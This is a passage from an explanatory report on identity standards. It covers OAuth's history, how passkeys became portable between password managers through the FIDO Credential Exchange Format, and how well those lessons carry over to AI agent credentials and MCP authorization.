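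Jones and Dzhuvinov see the growth in standards as healthy overall, and they note that blocking a proposal takes more effort than letting it through. In their example of successful resistance, Tony Nadalin, who had edited WS-Federation for IBM, delayed OAuth's Protected Resource Metadata for eight years. That example weakens the case for fewer standards, because MCP needed the document in 2025 to fix its first authorization design.

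Hammer had hoped for a ten-page profile of OAuth 2.0, "a 2.1 that's really 1.5", but doubted that the IETF would produce one. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2024), a draft by the editor who succeeded Hammer, is meant to replace OAuth 2.0 and its separate rules for bearer tokens with one document. It partly fulfils Hammer's hope, but is much longer than ten pages.

### Moving passkeys between suppliers

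A passkey replaces a password with a pair of keys. The user's phone or password manager keeps the private key, and the website stores the public one. The private key works only at that website, so a fake login page can't trick the user into giving it away. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, developed the standard with the W3C, the web's main standards body, and Apple, Google and Microsoft all back it. No serious competing format existed, so the argument was about whether users could move their passkeys from one provider to another.

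At first, users couldn't move passkeys from one supplier to another. A user who wanted to leave a supplier had to create a new passkey at every site. At two minutes a site, someone with 100 passkeys would need more than three hours. William Brown, who wrote a passkey library for the programming language Rust, also complained in *Passkeys* (2024) that Apple's password software had deleted the passkey his partner used for their home lighting.

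Suppliers had a technical reason for the delay. Password managers used to export passwords in an unencrypted file that anyone who obtained it could read. Mondello (2026) explains in *Switching Password Managers in 2026* that a criminal could trick someone into exporting a file of passkeys and sending it, which would defeat the main purpose of passkeys. Mondello works on passwords at Apple but was writing in a personal capacity.

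Password managers did much of the work to make passkeys portable. Developers from 1Password, Dashlane, Bitwarden and NordPass built a trial version in early 2023, according to Shic's *Security vendors join forces to make passkeys more portable for everyone*. 9to5Mac's *Passkey portability is finally here in iOS 26 and macOS Tahoe 26* (2025) quotes a statement that Dashlane presented the idea to the FIDO Alliance in Dublin in May 2023. These companies had the most to gain because Apple and Google preinstall their own password managers on phones.

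They produced two documents, one for the data and one for moving it. The first is the Credential Exchange Format. In much shortened form, a passkey for the distributor's tracker might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": { "major": 1, "minor": 0 },
  "exporterDisplayName": "Old Manager",
  "accounts": [{
    "items": [{
      "title": "Project tracker",
      "credentials": [{
        "type": "passkey",
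        "rpId": "tracker.distributor.example",
        "key": "MIGHAgEA..."
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The "key" line holds the private key itself, so the new manager can log in without the tracker detecting any change. The other document, the Credential Exchange Protocol, covers how to send this data securely. The FIDO Alliance's *Download Credential Exchange Specifications* listed the format as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, but the protocol was still a working draft.

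Phone users haven't had to wait for the protocol, because the format lets the operating system handle the transfer. Apple introduced transfers in September 2025, about three years after passkeys first came to the iPhone. Bitwarden announced support on Android in July 2026, and Google announced its own in September in *Switching password managers is easy and safe on Android* (Pralle and Desai, 2026). PhoneArena's *Android just quietly took away your password manager's biggest advantage* (2026) lists four managers that supported Android transfers at launch: Google's own, 1Password, Bitwarden and Dashlane. A manager that hasn't adopted the standard doesn't appear as a choice.

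Some data can still get lost. *Credential Exchange Format* (Léveillé, Islam and colleagues, 2026) requires the new manager to ignore fields it doesn't recognize, so a supplier's private additions may disappear. Items that another person has shared with the user don't transfer. Shic adds that passkeys with a hidden counter, which some sites use as a security check, can't move either. Mondello is enthusiastic about the transfers but advises people to keep the old app as a backup for as long as they can.

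Mondello treats the new transfers as an answer to the charge that passkeys were a scheme to trap customers. Brown's *Yep, Passkeys Still Have Problems* (2025), published three months after Apple introduced transfers, still called passkeys vendor lock-in. The developer Armin Ronacher worries about attestation, a signed statement of which make of device or software holds a key. If websites accepted only approved makes, they could refuse a passkey after a user moved it. For now this is mostly a potential problem, because Ronacher notes that Apple and Google don't provide these statements for ordinary consumer passkeys.

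The shared format has won, but it is too early to know how many customers will use it to switch password managers. Apple and Google still choose the default manager and control the transfer screen. In October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability* that passkeys were still a secondary way to log in. Independent password managers now have a chance to win over someone with 100 passkeys, which they lacked when switching took an afternoon.

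### How far the comparison holds for agents

Users could move passkeys from one password manager to another because the secret can be copied. The Credential Exchange Format also has an entry for API keys, so in principle it could carry the fixed keys that some agents use. It couldn't usefully carry an agent's Google certificate, because Google ties that certificate to a copy of the agent running in Google's cloud. The format also doesn't describe what an agent is allowed to do, and those permissions are harder to move than credentials.

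The incompatibilities between OAuth implementations in 2012 were tolerable because a developer could read Facebook's and Google's documentation and write separate code for each. An agent that reaches a new tracker while running unattended has no developer to do this. A capable model might read the tracker's documentation and work around the difference, but few security teams would want it to improvise how it logs in.

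Testing is also harder for agents than it was for SAML. With five login systems and five services, there were 25 combinations to check with SAML. When an agent uses an ID-JAG, its client and the service's authorization server must also follow the rules, so five products in each of the four roles make 625 combinations. MCP's rules can also change twice a year.

| Condition | Effect in earlier contests | Does it hold for agents? | Where the comparison fails |
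|---|---|---|---|
| Large buyers want a choice of suppliers | Retailers with their own customers could refuse Passport; employers wanted one login for many companies' software | Partly; large companies are asking for central control, but suppliers hold MCP's votes | Retailers could wait before joining Passport, whereas many companies already have agents that received an identity automatically |
| Conformance tests | Certification gave OpenID Connect vendors a reason to follow the same rules | Partly; the Las Vegas event tests real products, but one success with one partner is enough to take part | An agent's request depends on more products, and the specifications change faster |
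| An incumbent's installed base | Active Directory kept its customers through the SAML and Kerberos disputes; Passport's accounts did not win over large websites | Yes, for Microsoft, Okta and Google in company logins; less so for public websites | Earlier systems held people's accounts, while one company may create hundreds of agents on several clouds |
| Optional features | OAuth 2.0 spread quickly, but code for one provider often failed with another | Yes; MCP's authorization rules are optional, and login products differ in their support for "resource" | Developers could adapt their code to each provider in advance, but an agent may meet a service for the first time while it is working |
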